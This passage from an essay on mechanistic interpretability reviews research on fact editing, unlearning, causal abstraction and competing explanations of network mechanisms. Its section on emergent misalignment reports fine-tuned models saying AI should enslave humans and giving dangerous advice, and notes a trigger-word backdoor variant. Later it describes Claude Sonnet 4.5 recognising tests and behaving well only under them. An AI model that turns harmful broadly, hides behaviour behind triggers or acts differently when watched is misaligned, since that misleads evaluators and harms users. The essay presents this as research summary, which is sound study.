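| Fact forcing | Noisy subject | Raises the probability of "Spain" |

They made each edit with ROME, with MEMIT, and with fine-tuning of one layer or of five. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left far more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest in fact forcing with fine-tuning, which uses the same noisy input as tracing, but even there the gain was only about 3 points. Tracing hardly helped with fact erasure, where one would expect a fact's location to matter most.

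A successful edit therefore does not confirm that the model stored the fact in the edited layer, and a peak in the tracing results does not identify the best layer to edit. This does not show that tracing is worthless or that it located the facts wrongly. Hase and colleagues say that the two methods address different questions. Tracing is used to find where activations carry information about the answer during a run, and editing is used to find which weights to change to get another answer. Tracing did draw attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Zhang and Nanda's finding that the tracing peak in GPT-2 XL depends on the use of noise is more direct evidence about whether tracing locates facts correctly.

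Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some of them do. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a fact equally well. If so, a successful edit to one of these layers would not show which layer originally stored the fact.

### Edits at random locations

The same problem arises for behaviours. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier work had trained a probe on every head to separate true from false answers, picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and steered their outputs along the difference in means between the two kinds of answer. This made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated the steering on 16 random sets of 16 heads, and it worked much less well, which looks like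 strong evidence that truthfulness is localised in the chosen heads.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple steering vectors with the best edit they could find at each location. They trained small additions to the heads' outputs on pairs of true and false answers, with an objective that raises the probability of the true one. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way made the model about as truthful and informative as the same training did when it wasn't restricted to particular heads. The trained edits often worked equally well at random sets of 16 heads. The researchers also tried 24 randomly chosen single heads and found five that were as effective on their own, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

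The chosen heads may have done better in the first experiment because of the method. The probes and the steering vectors use the same activations, so a head with a poor probe is also likely to get a noisy steering vector. The chosen heads were still slightly better on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rank fixed answers, and Wang and Veitch accept that these heads may play some special role in what the model "knows". Their result covers one behaviour in one model, but one case is enough to show that a precise and highly effective edit can succeed in a place with no special connection to the behaviour.

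### When the location does matter

Knowing where a model stores a fact matters more for removing the fact than for changing an answer. If an edit only blocks the route from the stored fact to the output, a different prompt or a little more training may make the model output the fact again.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compared two ways of choosing which components to fine-tune. Causal tracing and similar methods select components with a large effect on the output. The alternative is to select the layers that first retrieve the fact. To find these layers for a dataset of athletes and their sports, Guo and colleagues trained probes at every layer to predict the sport, and chose the MLP layers over which the probes' accuracy rises quickly. They then fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing the same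 number of parameters with each method.

The edits to the lookup layers carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where the models gave the new sport over 40% more often than under the other methods. Guo and colleagues also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. As much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. After some of the tracing-based edits, the original sport could still be decoded almost perfectly from the early layers with probes.

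The probe result is partly circular, because Guo and colleagues used probes to choose the lookup layers in the first place. The multiple-choice and retraining results avoid this problem, but the retraining comparison covers only the athletes. On CounterFact, the models could not relearn the facts after any of the edits, so the test did not distinguish the methods. Guo and colleagues see their results as qualifying Hase and colleagues' conclusion, in that an account of the steps by which a model recalls a fact can be a useful guide to editing, even though tracing the output may be a poor one.

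None of these studies could verify the locations it identified, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore built models in which they chose the location themselves. They trained one- and seven-billion-parameter versions of the open OLMo models on personal details of invented people, whom they divided into six groups. They let the data about each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then ran existing unlearning methods on half of the groups and measured whether the weights that changed were the ones that held the data. A score of 0.5 means a method did no better than chance at separating those weights from the rest, and 1 means it separated them perfectly.

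On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while a method given the right weights in advance scored 0.915. Judged by the models' answers alone, SimNPO had removed the addresses almost as well as the other method. But when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on other data and asked for the addresses up to 200 times, the model edited by the method given the right weights leaked the fewest. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, however, SimNPO did equally well in this test without finding the weights.

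The random placement makes this a severe test. Two of the methods select whole layers or modules, so they could hardly match storage scattered over individual weights, though their precision was no better within the modules they changed. Real training may also spread facts differently. But in these models, as in the Space Needle example, the old information could survive an intervention that produced the right answers.

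Locating facts before editing them remains common. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that choosing individual neurons gave more successful and better-contained edits than earlier methods based on causal tracing. However, according to Boglioni and colleagues, Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that success at unlearning did not depend on targeting the parameters identified by localisation. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes causal tracing as a step that identifies the layer to edit "or motivates a fixed choice of" one. Hase and colleagues' results support a fixed choice, since the layer predicted editing success and the tracing effect for the particular fact did not.

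Fine-tuning adds a further difficulty, because the components that perform a task can change during training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on several tasks and re-extracted each task's circuit at each step. The attention components in the circuits changed a great deal, even on a task the model could already do well, while the MLP components changed much less. A researcher who locates a circuit and then trains only that circuit may freeze components that the model would have come to use. Chen and colleagues think this approach has seemed to work because people mostly apply it to factual knowledge, which depends more on the MLP layers.

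### Emergent misalignment

With ROME, the researcher decides what the new weights should do, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning she chooses only the training examples, and the model may learn something much broader than they show. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice.

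Another language model graded the answers. On eight questions the researchers selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The 20% figure therefore depends on the choice of questions as much as on the model. The effect was also weaker in most of the open models they tried.

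The control datasets narrow down the cause.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to the selected questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no reason given | About 20% |
| Secure code | None |
| The same insecure code, which the user requests for a purpose such as a security class | Almost none |
| Mostly harmless answers, plus some that comply with harmful requests | Few, though the model complies with harmful requests more often |
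| Insecure code only when the prompt contains a trigger word | About 50% with the trigger, under 0.1% without it |

The security-class dataset is the most informative control because its answers contain the same code and only the request differs, so learning to write insecure code is not enough to produce the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, which harms users who trust it in the first dataset. The fourth row shows that the model has not simply lost its tendency to refuse, and the last row shows that ordinary testing could miss the problem.

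These experiments describe the effect and support an etiological explanation of it, namely that training on covertly insecure code caused the model to give harmful answers. It would not have given them after training on the secure code. The experiments leave open why gradient descent produces a broad change from narrow examples that a narrow change would also fit, and what the trained model computes when it answers a question about ruling the world. Answering the second question requires a constitutive explanation, which an answer to the first would not provide.

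### Features and directions in misaligned models

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took up the second question in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that the effect also occurred outside code, after training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance and after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, and looked for features that had become more active.

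One feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models' activations made such answers less frequent. The feature's activity also distinguished the misaligned models in the study from the others.

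This finds a direction that controls the effect. It goes further than most steering results because the feature is more active in misaligned models even without intervention, but it does not establish a mechanism. Subtracting a direction could cancel harmful behaviour that has another source, much as editing one layer can override a fact stored in another. The label "toxic persona" describes the texts that activate the feature, but does not explain how a question about politics activates it or how later layers turn it into a particular answer.

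Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked at much smaller changes to the weights in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct misaligned by training only nine rank-one adapters. An adapter of this kind leaves the original matrix W alone and adds a term to its output:

output = Wx + (a·x)b

The vector b is fixed after training, and the number a·x determines how much of b the adapter adds. ROME's edit has the same form, with b equal to v* − Wk* and a proportional to C⁻¹k*. ROME uses a formula to compute these vectors for a single subject, whereas gradient descent finds the adapters' vectors from thousands of examples.

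Because each adapter's activity is a single number, the researchers could follow it from prompt to prompt and intervene on one adapter at a time. They found that six of the nine contributed to misalignment in general, while two were specific to the subject of the training data. They also computed a direction by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Removing this direction greatly reduced misaligned answers, even in models fine-tuned on other datasets and with larger adapters.

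Removing the direction provides evidence that the model naturally depends on it, which adding a direction cannot do. The transfer suggests that different kinds of harmful training data lead to a similar internal change. The work on single adapters comes closest to an explanation, since it identifies the parts that training added and sorts them by what they contribute. It does not explain what makes a·x large on a given question or what the rest of the model does with b. Both depend on the original weights, which make up nearly all of the model.

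*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, starts from a trait rather than a misaligned model. Given a description of a trait such as "evil" or "sycophantic", an automated procedure writes system prompts that encourage or discourage it, collects the model's answers, and takes the difference in mean activations as the trait's vector. Chen's group fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on various datasets, some harmful and others merely wrong. The shift in activations along a trait's vector correlated with how strongly the fine-tuned model showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. The vectors are therefore useful for monitoring traits, and steering along them gave some control over the traits. But a correlation between a shift and a behaviour doesn't show which computation links them, because a trait could change many things in a model at once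 and the vector would reflect their average.

### Why training favours the broad change

In the same paper, Runjin Chen and colleagues added the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and stopped adding it afterwards. The model acquired less of the trait. Because the vector was already present during training, the weights did not have to change as much to produce it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Daniel Tan and colleagues, reports a similar effect from prompts. When a system prompt asked for the bad behaviour during training, the model showed less of it later without that prompt. The security-class dataset may work in the same way, because the request already accounts for the flaws in the code.

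These results show how to weaken the broad change, but they don't explain why the model doesn't learn the narrow one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They found that a narrow solution exists, such as a model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves normally. To get it, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. The broad solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one for a change of a given size, and it was less sensitive to small disturbances. Its direction also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining.

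This explains the training outcome as well as describing it, because it identifies two solutions that gradient descent could have reached and gives measurable reasons why it reached one of them. A model that is harmful only about medicine has to detect the subject and change the answer, while a generally harmful model only has to change the answer. That may be why the broad solution is more efficient, although the comparison of losses does not itself establish this.

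The explanation also depends on a direction that existed before fine-tuning. Miles Wang and colleagues got misaligned answers from the original GPT-4o by adding this direction, so fine-tuning may mostly have strengthened an existing tendency to write as a certain kind of character. One could explain why pretraining makes the direction so influential without learning how later layers use it to compose an answer.

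## Different mechanisms that fit the same evidence

A successful edit shows that a change somewhere in a model can produce a chosen output, but many different mechanisms would allow that. An experiment gives better evidence of which mechanism the model uses if the candidate mechanisms would produce different results.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One researcher thinks it computes x + y and then adds z, and another thinks it computes y + z and then adds x. Both hypotheses give the right sum for every input, so checking the network's answers on more inputs cannot show which is right. If the researchers agree on which activation holds the intermediate result, they can run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 9), copy that activation, and paste it into a run on a base input, (1, 2, 3). Without the change, the answer to the base input is 6. If the activation holds x + y,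 the pasted value is 9 and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds y + z, the pasted value is 14 and the network should answer 1 + 14 = 15.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this swap an interchange intervention. It fixes a variable at the value it would have on a different input. In a neural network this is activation patching, but the researchers also make the same swap in the hypothesised algorithm and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

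One pair of inputs can still be misleading. An activation that held only z would also give 12, because 1 + 2 + 9 = 12, and one that held x + z would give 15. Changing the source to (4, 7, 9) gives a different result for each possibility in this table.

| What the activation holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 9) | Answer with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| y + z | 15 | 17 |
| x + z | 15 | 15 |
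| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 11 |
| z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 18 | 20 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

### Causal abstraction

The general theory behind this test is causal abstraction. It treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models, each a set of variables with rules for computing some from others. The researcher also has to propose an alignment. As *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines it, an alignment assigns to each variable in the algorithm a set of variables in the network, and a function that translates their values. If τ translates the network's states and ω translates interventions on it, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network when

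τ(network run with intervention i) = algorithm run with intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that the translation covers. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. Researchers usually cannot try every case, so they sample pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

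An algorithm's variables often do not correspond to particular neurons. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task from animal psychology in which the subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. In earlier work on a network trained for this task, they could not map the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons, but they could after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer. Distributed alignment search, the method at issue in the dispute over GPT-2's inactive pathway, looks for such rotations by gradient descent, so the test includes a component that the researchers have trained to make their hypothesis succeed.

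### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. The researcher replaces activations in ways that should leave the answer unchanged if the hypothesis is right. If an activation in the adding network holds x + y, replacing its value on (1, 2, 3) with its value on (2, 1, 9) should leave the answer at 6, because x + y is 3 in both cases. If the activation instead holds y + z, the pasted value is 10 and the answer becomes 11.

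In a full test, the researcher makes many such replacements at once. They replace activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from random inputs, then measure how much of the model's performance remains. If the explanation omits something important, performance should drop.

However, a hypothesis can pass because it is vague. The hypothesis "this activation depends somehow on x, y and z" permits swaps only between identical inputs, so the swaps change nothing. A high score is therefore more informative when the hypothesis permits many swaps.

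### Counting the explanations that pass

Several explanations may still fit the evidence after demanding tests. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out the alternatives. Often the evidence only narrows the options to what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does.

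In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit the evidence in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits by deleting everything outside each candidate circuit. They counted a candidate as perfect if what remained still computed XOR, and 85 candidates passed. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

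For example, suppose a single neuron's activation is a + b, where the inputs a and b are each 0 or 1. The neuron is an OR gate if the cutoff is 0.5 and an AND gate if the cutoff is 1.5. XOR can use either gate, since it means "a or b, but not both".

Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. The evidence therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or which neurons implemented it.

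The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

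The circuit counts are high partly because the criterion is lenient. A circuit passes if it can compute XOR on its own, even if the full network gets its answer from other neurons. Testing whether the network needs each circuit would probably eliminate some of the 85. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because every swap had the effect the algorithm predicted. But two binary inputs have only four combinations, so it is not surprising that many hypotheses agree on them. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

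### When the map can be anything

Méloux and colleagues matched variables only to groups of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map from activations to variables can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
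- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations, so that no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the assumption that different inputs produce different activations almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The assumption that every output is reachable can fail in theory, but language models seem to satisfy it in practice.

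The adding network helps explain why the result holds. The map turns an activation into a list of variables, the researcher replaces one entry, and the inverse map turns the list back into an activation. After a swap between (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 9), the list contains entries from two inputs. If the map is flexible enough, no real input produces that combination, so the inverse can send it to any activation, including one that makes the network answer 12. Another researcher's map could send it to an activation that makes the same network answer 15, and both researchers could report a perfect score.

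Sutter and colleagues also trained neural networks to serve as such maps. On the indirect-object task, they tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With an eight-layer map, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters matched this algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, even at the start, when its weights were random. The model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Smaller models that never learned the task also matched the algorithm. A model that cannot choose the right name can hardly contain the mechanism for choosing it, so the map must have supplied much of the computation.

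Linear maps gave a more believable result, with scores that followed the model's progress and came close to perfect only at the end of training. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps also did much worse in the third layer than in earlier layers, which suggests that the variables are easier to find early in the network. Non-linear maps showed no such difference between layers.

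### Restricting the maps

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, but a linear search could miss variables that a network stores in another form. There is some reason to prefer linear maps, since later layers can plausibly read a variable that is linearly decodable. However, Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the sequence in the vector's magnitude. At the time, they knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had shown a causal variable to have a non-linear form.

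The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that every hypothesis passes if the maps are unrestricted, but a true one may fail if they must be linear. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the model encodes the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. They argue that a network does implement every algorithm that some map matches to it, because the map provides a way to control the network in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. One of their examples is a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. It compares the objects in the first pair and computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without comparing the second pair separately. The missing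 comparison can be worked out from the other two results. For example, if the pairs are alike and the first pair matches, the second must match too. Under a suitable map, the circuit therefore implements the algorithm that compares each pair.

Using the map is somewhat contrived. To set "the first pair matches" to true, a researcher has to fix the result of the first comparison and also rewire the final step so that it ignores the first pair. Many people would say the circuit does not really use the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about explanation, and that a good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. A child who compares shapes and faces by a general method should also be able to compare arrows, once she can tell up from down. A map that has little to do with how the system works gives no reason to expect similar success in new cases.

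The experiments support them on this point. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names absent from the maps' training data. An ordinary held-out test would have missed this failure. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues report that variables found with linear maps have helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. In one example, the task asks whether a price lies between two others, and the altered version changes the currency.

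### Linear maps can fail too

A linear map is still flexible enough to create a false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that a language model uses the subject's gender to decide whether the verb is singular or plural. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are".

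Suppose an activation has two coordinates, g and n. The first is 1 for "woman" and −1 for "man", and has no influence on the verb. The second is the number of the subject, and the model writes a plural verb when n is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each. Now define new coordinates by the invertible linear map

(g, n) → (g, n − 2g)

The map changes the "man" sentence from (−1, −1) to (−1, 1) and the "woman" sentence from (1, −1) to (1, −3). Copying the first new coordinate from "woman" into "man" gives (1, 1). Adding 2g to the second entry converts this back to g = 1 and n = 3, and the model now writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb, but the effect comes from the map, which mixes gender into the second coordinate.

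A rotation cannot do this here, because patching one direction of a rotated space could raise n by at most 1, from −1 to 0, by the calculation in the earlier example of an inactive pathway. Other linear maps can also stretch the space, which makes larger shifts possible. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can always connect a direction that separates the inputs to a direction that steers the output, if the inputs form tight enough groups. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. The model may use the steering direction all the time, as it does with number in ordinary sentences, unlike the dormant direction in the inactive pathway.

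The team found such a connection in Pythia-1B. Nobody would seriously propose that hypothesis, but the same thing happened with one that researchers had thought plausible. When people add 27 and 64 on paper, they carry a 1 from the ones to the tens. If a model has a variable for carrying, then replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations alone did not find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions found a subspace where these swaps worked.

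Removing those two dimensions from the activations only lowered the model's arithmetic accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. Almost half of all pairs of digits add up to ten or more, so a model that lost its only record of the carry should make far more mistakes. The researchers note that later layers may repair some of the damage, so the ablation does not completely rule out that the model uses the subspace. But they could also connect the direction that separates sums with and without a carry to changes in the answer other than 10, which a genuine carry variable would not explain.

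They also suggest moving the activation around the two-dimensional subspace and recording the output at each point. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the activations from unmodified sentences already lay in the region that produces their own verb form. In the two false matches, one direction separated the inputs and a perpendicular direction changed the output.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

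A dispute about small networks shows how researchers try to choose between explanations that both seem to fit the evidence. The networks work with a mathematical group, which is a set of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Each network receives two rearrangements and has to name the single one with the same effect as performing them in turn.

In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued that such networks use representations, which in this branch of mathematics are matrices that stand for the operations. Multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two operations. To score a candidate answer, the network multiplies this product by the matrix that undoes the candidate and takes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). The trace is largest when the candidate is right, because the product and the undoing matrix then cancel, leaving the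 matrix that changes nothing. The Clock algorithm for modular addition is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, gives a different account of networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects. According to the paper, neurons respond to cosets, sets of related rearrangements such as all those that move object 1 to position 2. The network computes which of these sets contain the answer, and enough of them together leave only one possibility.

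An example with three objects shows why outputs alone may not be enough to decide between the accounts. Swapping the objects in positions 2 and 3 and then those in positions 1 and 2 sends object 1 to position 2, object 2 to position 3 and object 3 to position 1. Suppose one network uses cosets and scores each candidate by the number of objects it sends to the right position. The correct rearrangement scores 3, the three single swaps score 1 each, and the other two candidates score 0. Suppose another network uses matrices with a 1 wherever an object moves to a position and 0 elsewhere. The trace also counts the objects that the candidate and the correct rearrangement send to the same position, so the two networks produce exactly the same scores through different intermediate steps.

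Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the two published mechanisms as inconsistent with each other. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), by Wu and others, re-examines the same setting and reports structure that both accounts missed. It offers a more complete description as a step towards unifying them.

To compare the accounts, the paper turns each one into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. Running all 14,400 pairs of inputs for five objects proves the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. Someone who knows how the network works can treat many cases together and finish the proof with less computation. The proof has to allow for the worst that any unexplained part of the network could do, so a poor explanation gives a long proof, a weak guarantee or both. The new account gave shorter proofs with stronger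 guarantees than the earlier ones did.

This is a stricter standard than most interpretability work meets, because a vague description cannot produce a useful guarantee. The comparison is not completely neutral, because the same team translated its rivals' accounts into proofs and could have made them look worse than necessary. Two different mechanisms could also in principle do equally well, because the proofs concern accuracy. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* itself says researchers should treat proposed mechanisms as theories until they have tested them thoroughly.

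### Tests on random networks

Researchers can test whether a method is too permissive by applying it to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which automated interpretability scores were high even on random structure. These scores measure how well a language model's description of a feature predicts when the feature is active on new text. Random weights still give every word its own vector, so a feature that responds to "coffee" can exist without any training. A description of that feature may be accurate without revealing anything the network has learned to do.

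In a famous neuroscience study reported in 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond because the researchers ran thousands of statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. In another 2025 paper, Méloux and colleagues use the term "dead salmons" for interpretability results that researchers can also obtain from random networks.

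If a random network also scores high, a high score is weak evidence for the finding in the trained network, though the finding may still be true. Researchers should therefore ask how much higher the trained network scores. By that standard, Sutter and colleagues' linear maps passed and their eight-layer maps failed. However, this comparison would probably not expose the false carry variable, because a random network is unlikely to contain a direction that adds 10 to the answer.

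### Does it matter if the explanations predict alike?

Explanatory pluralism is the view that different purposes may call for different explanations of the same thing. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one correct division into parts, and they apply pluralism to sparse autoencoders. These divide a model's activations into more or fewer features depending on the settings a researcher chooses. There may be no single true set of features, though researchers tend to see this variation as a failure to find it.

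Pluralism of this kind does not resolve the cases that Méloux and colleagues counted, because they treated two explanations as conflicting only if both had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way. They concede that someone who only needs to predict or control a network may not care which explanation is correct. They also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

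The comparison with physics works only if the explanations predict the same result for every experiment. The hypotheses about the adding network predict the same answer for every sum but different results for the first swap. The false carry variable correctly predicts the effect of a swap but wrongly predicts the effect of an ablation. Explanations may also differ on unfamiliar inputs or after further training, the cases that Geiger and colleagues emphasise. The choice between two explanations can still matter a great deal if they have agreed only on the tests run so far.

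If no experiment could distinguish between two mechanisms, researchers would have to choose on other grounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest favoring explanations that are simple and hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its fit to the data by more than it adds in complexity. But they list three measures of simplicity, which can rank explanations differently: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity would be enough to choose between explanations of their networks, and ask whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise different explanation.

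Any of the 45,000 readings of the XOR network can be used to predict its outputs, since they all give the right ones. But deleting a neuron without breaking the network requires knowing whether the full network relies on that neuron, and the readings can differ on this.

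## When an effect is enough without an explanation

Anyone who only wants the XOR network's answers can use whichever reading they like, and many people who work with language models are in a similar position. They want a model to be more polite or to stop making a particular mistake, and they don't much mind how a method achieves this. Some interpretability researchers think the field should adopt the same attitude. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

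1. The aim of studying a model's internals is to predict and change its behaviour.
2. Researchers can measure progress towards this aim on tasks that stand in for it.
3. A full account of a large model's mechanisms may be too complex for anyone to grasp.
4. So researchers should judge a method by its measured success, whether or not it reveals a mechanism.

### The pragmatic case

Neel Nanda and other members of a Google DeepMind interpretability team defend a view like this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but now wants work that produces useful results within about ten years and helps the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) go well.

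Nobody can experiment on future models, so the Google DeepMind team recommends proxy tasks, which are objective tests that researchers can run now. Success on a good proxy task would persuade researchers that they had come closer to their goal. The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team stresses that the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model.

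The team drew a similar lesson from its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features, but it could not tell how a given error affected their usefulness. It learned more from a proxy task that tested whether a probe built on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe. The team had predicted that it would, and this turned out to be mostly false.

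In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for the third premise. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but people want an explanation about a paragraph long, which is less than a kilobyte and at least a billion times smaller. If such a short description could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short description also has to leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the field has a poor record. In a 2023 study, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

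Other researchers have called for "prosaic interpretability", which means starting from observations of how models behave and trying not to assume a theory of how networks work. One of their favourite examples is the reversal curse, found by Owain Evans and colleagues: models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that require "B is A". This resembles what Siegel and Craver call a phenomenological law, since it describes a dependence without explaining its cause. Critics of the name "prosaic interpretability" point out that such studies hardly look inside the model.

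### What the argument establishes

The conclusion is less radical than it sounds, because the Google DeepMind team lets a proxy task be a test of understanding. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, ablating it should make the model comply with harmful requests, and checking whether it does counts as a proxy task. Most experiments that Zhong and colleagues used to tell the Clock from the Pizza would also count by that standard. The team also says that ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several. It objects to research whose only measure of success is internal, such as reconstruction error.

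The complexity argument is convincing against a short explanation of everything a large model does, but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, which can leave out most of the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere. Weather forecasts still rely on equations for how air moves, warms and carries water, and these describe a mechanism on a larger scale. The comparison therefore supports choosing a coarser level of explanation, as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. They favour representation engineering, which looks for and manipulates patterns of activity across many neurons. Their worry about unusual cases applies to this method too, because a steering vector is an even shorter description than a circuit, and a few hundred test prompts may include none of those cases.

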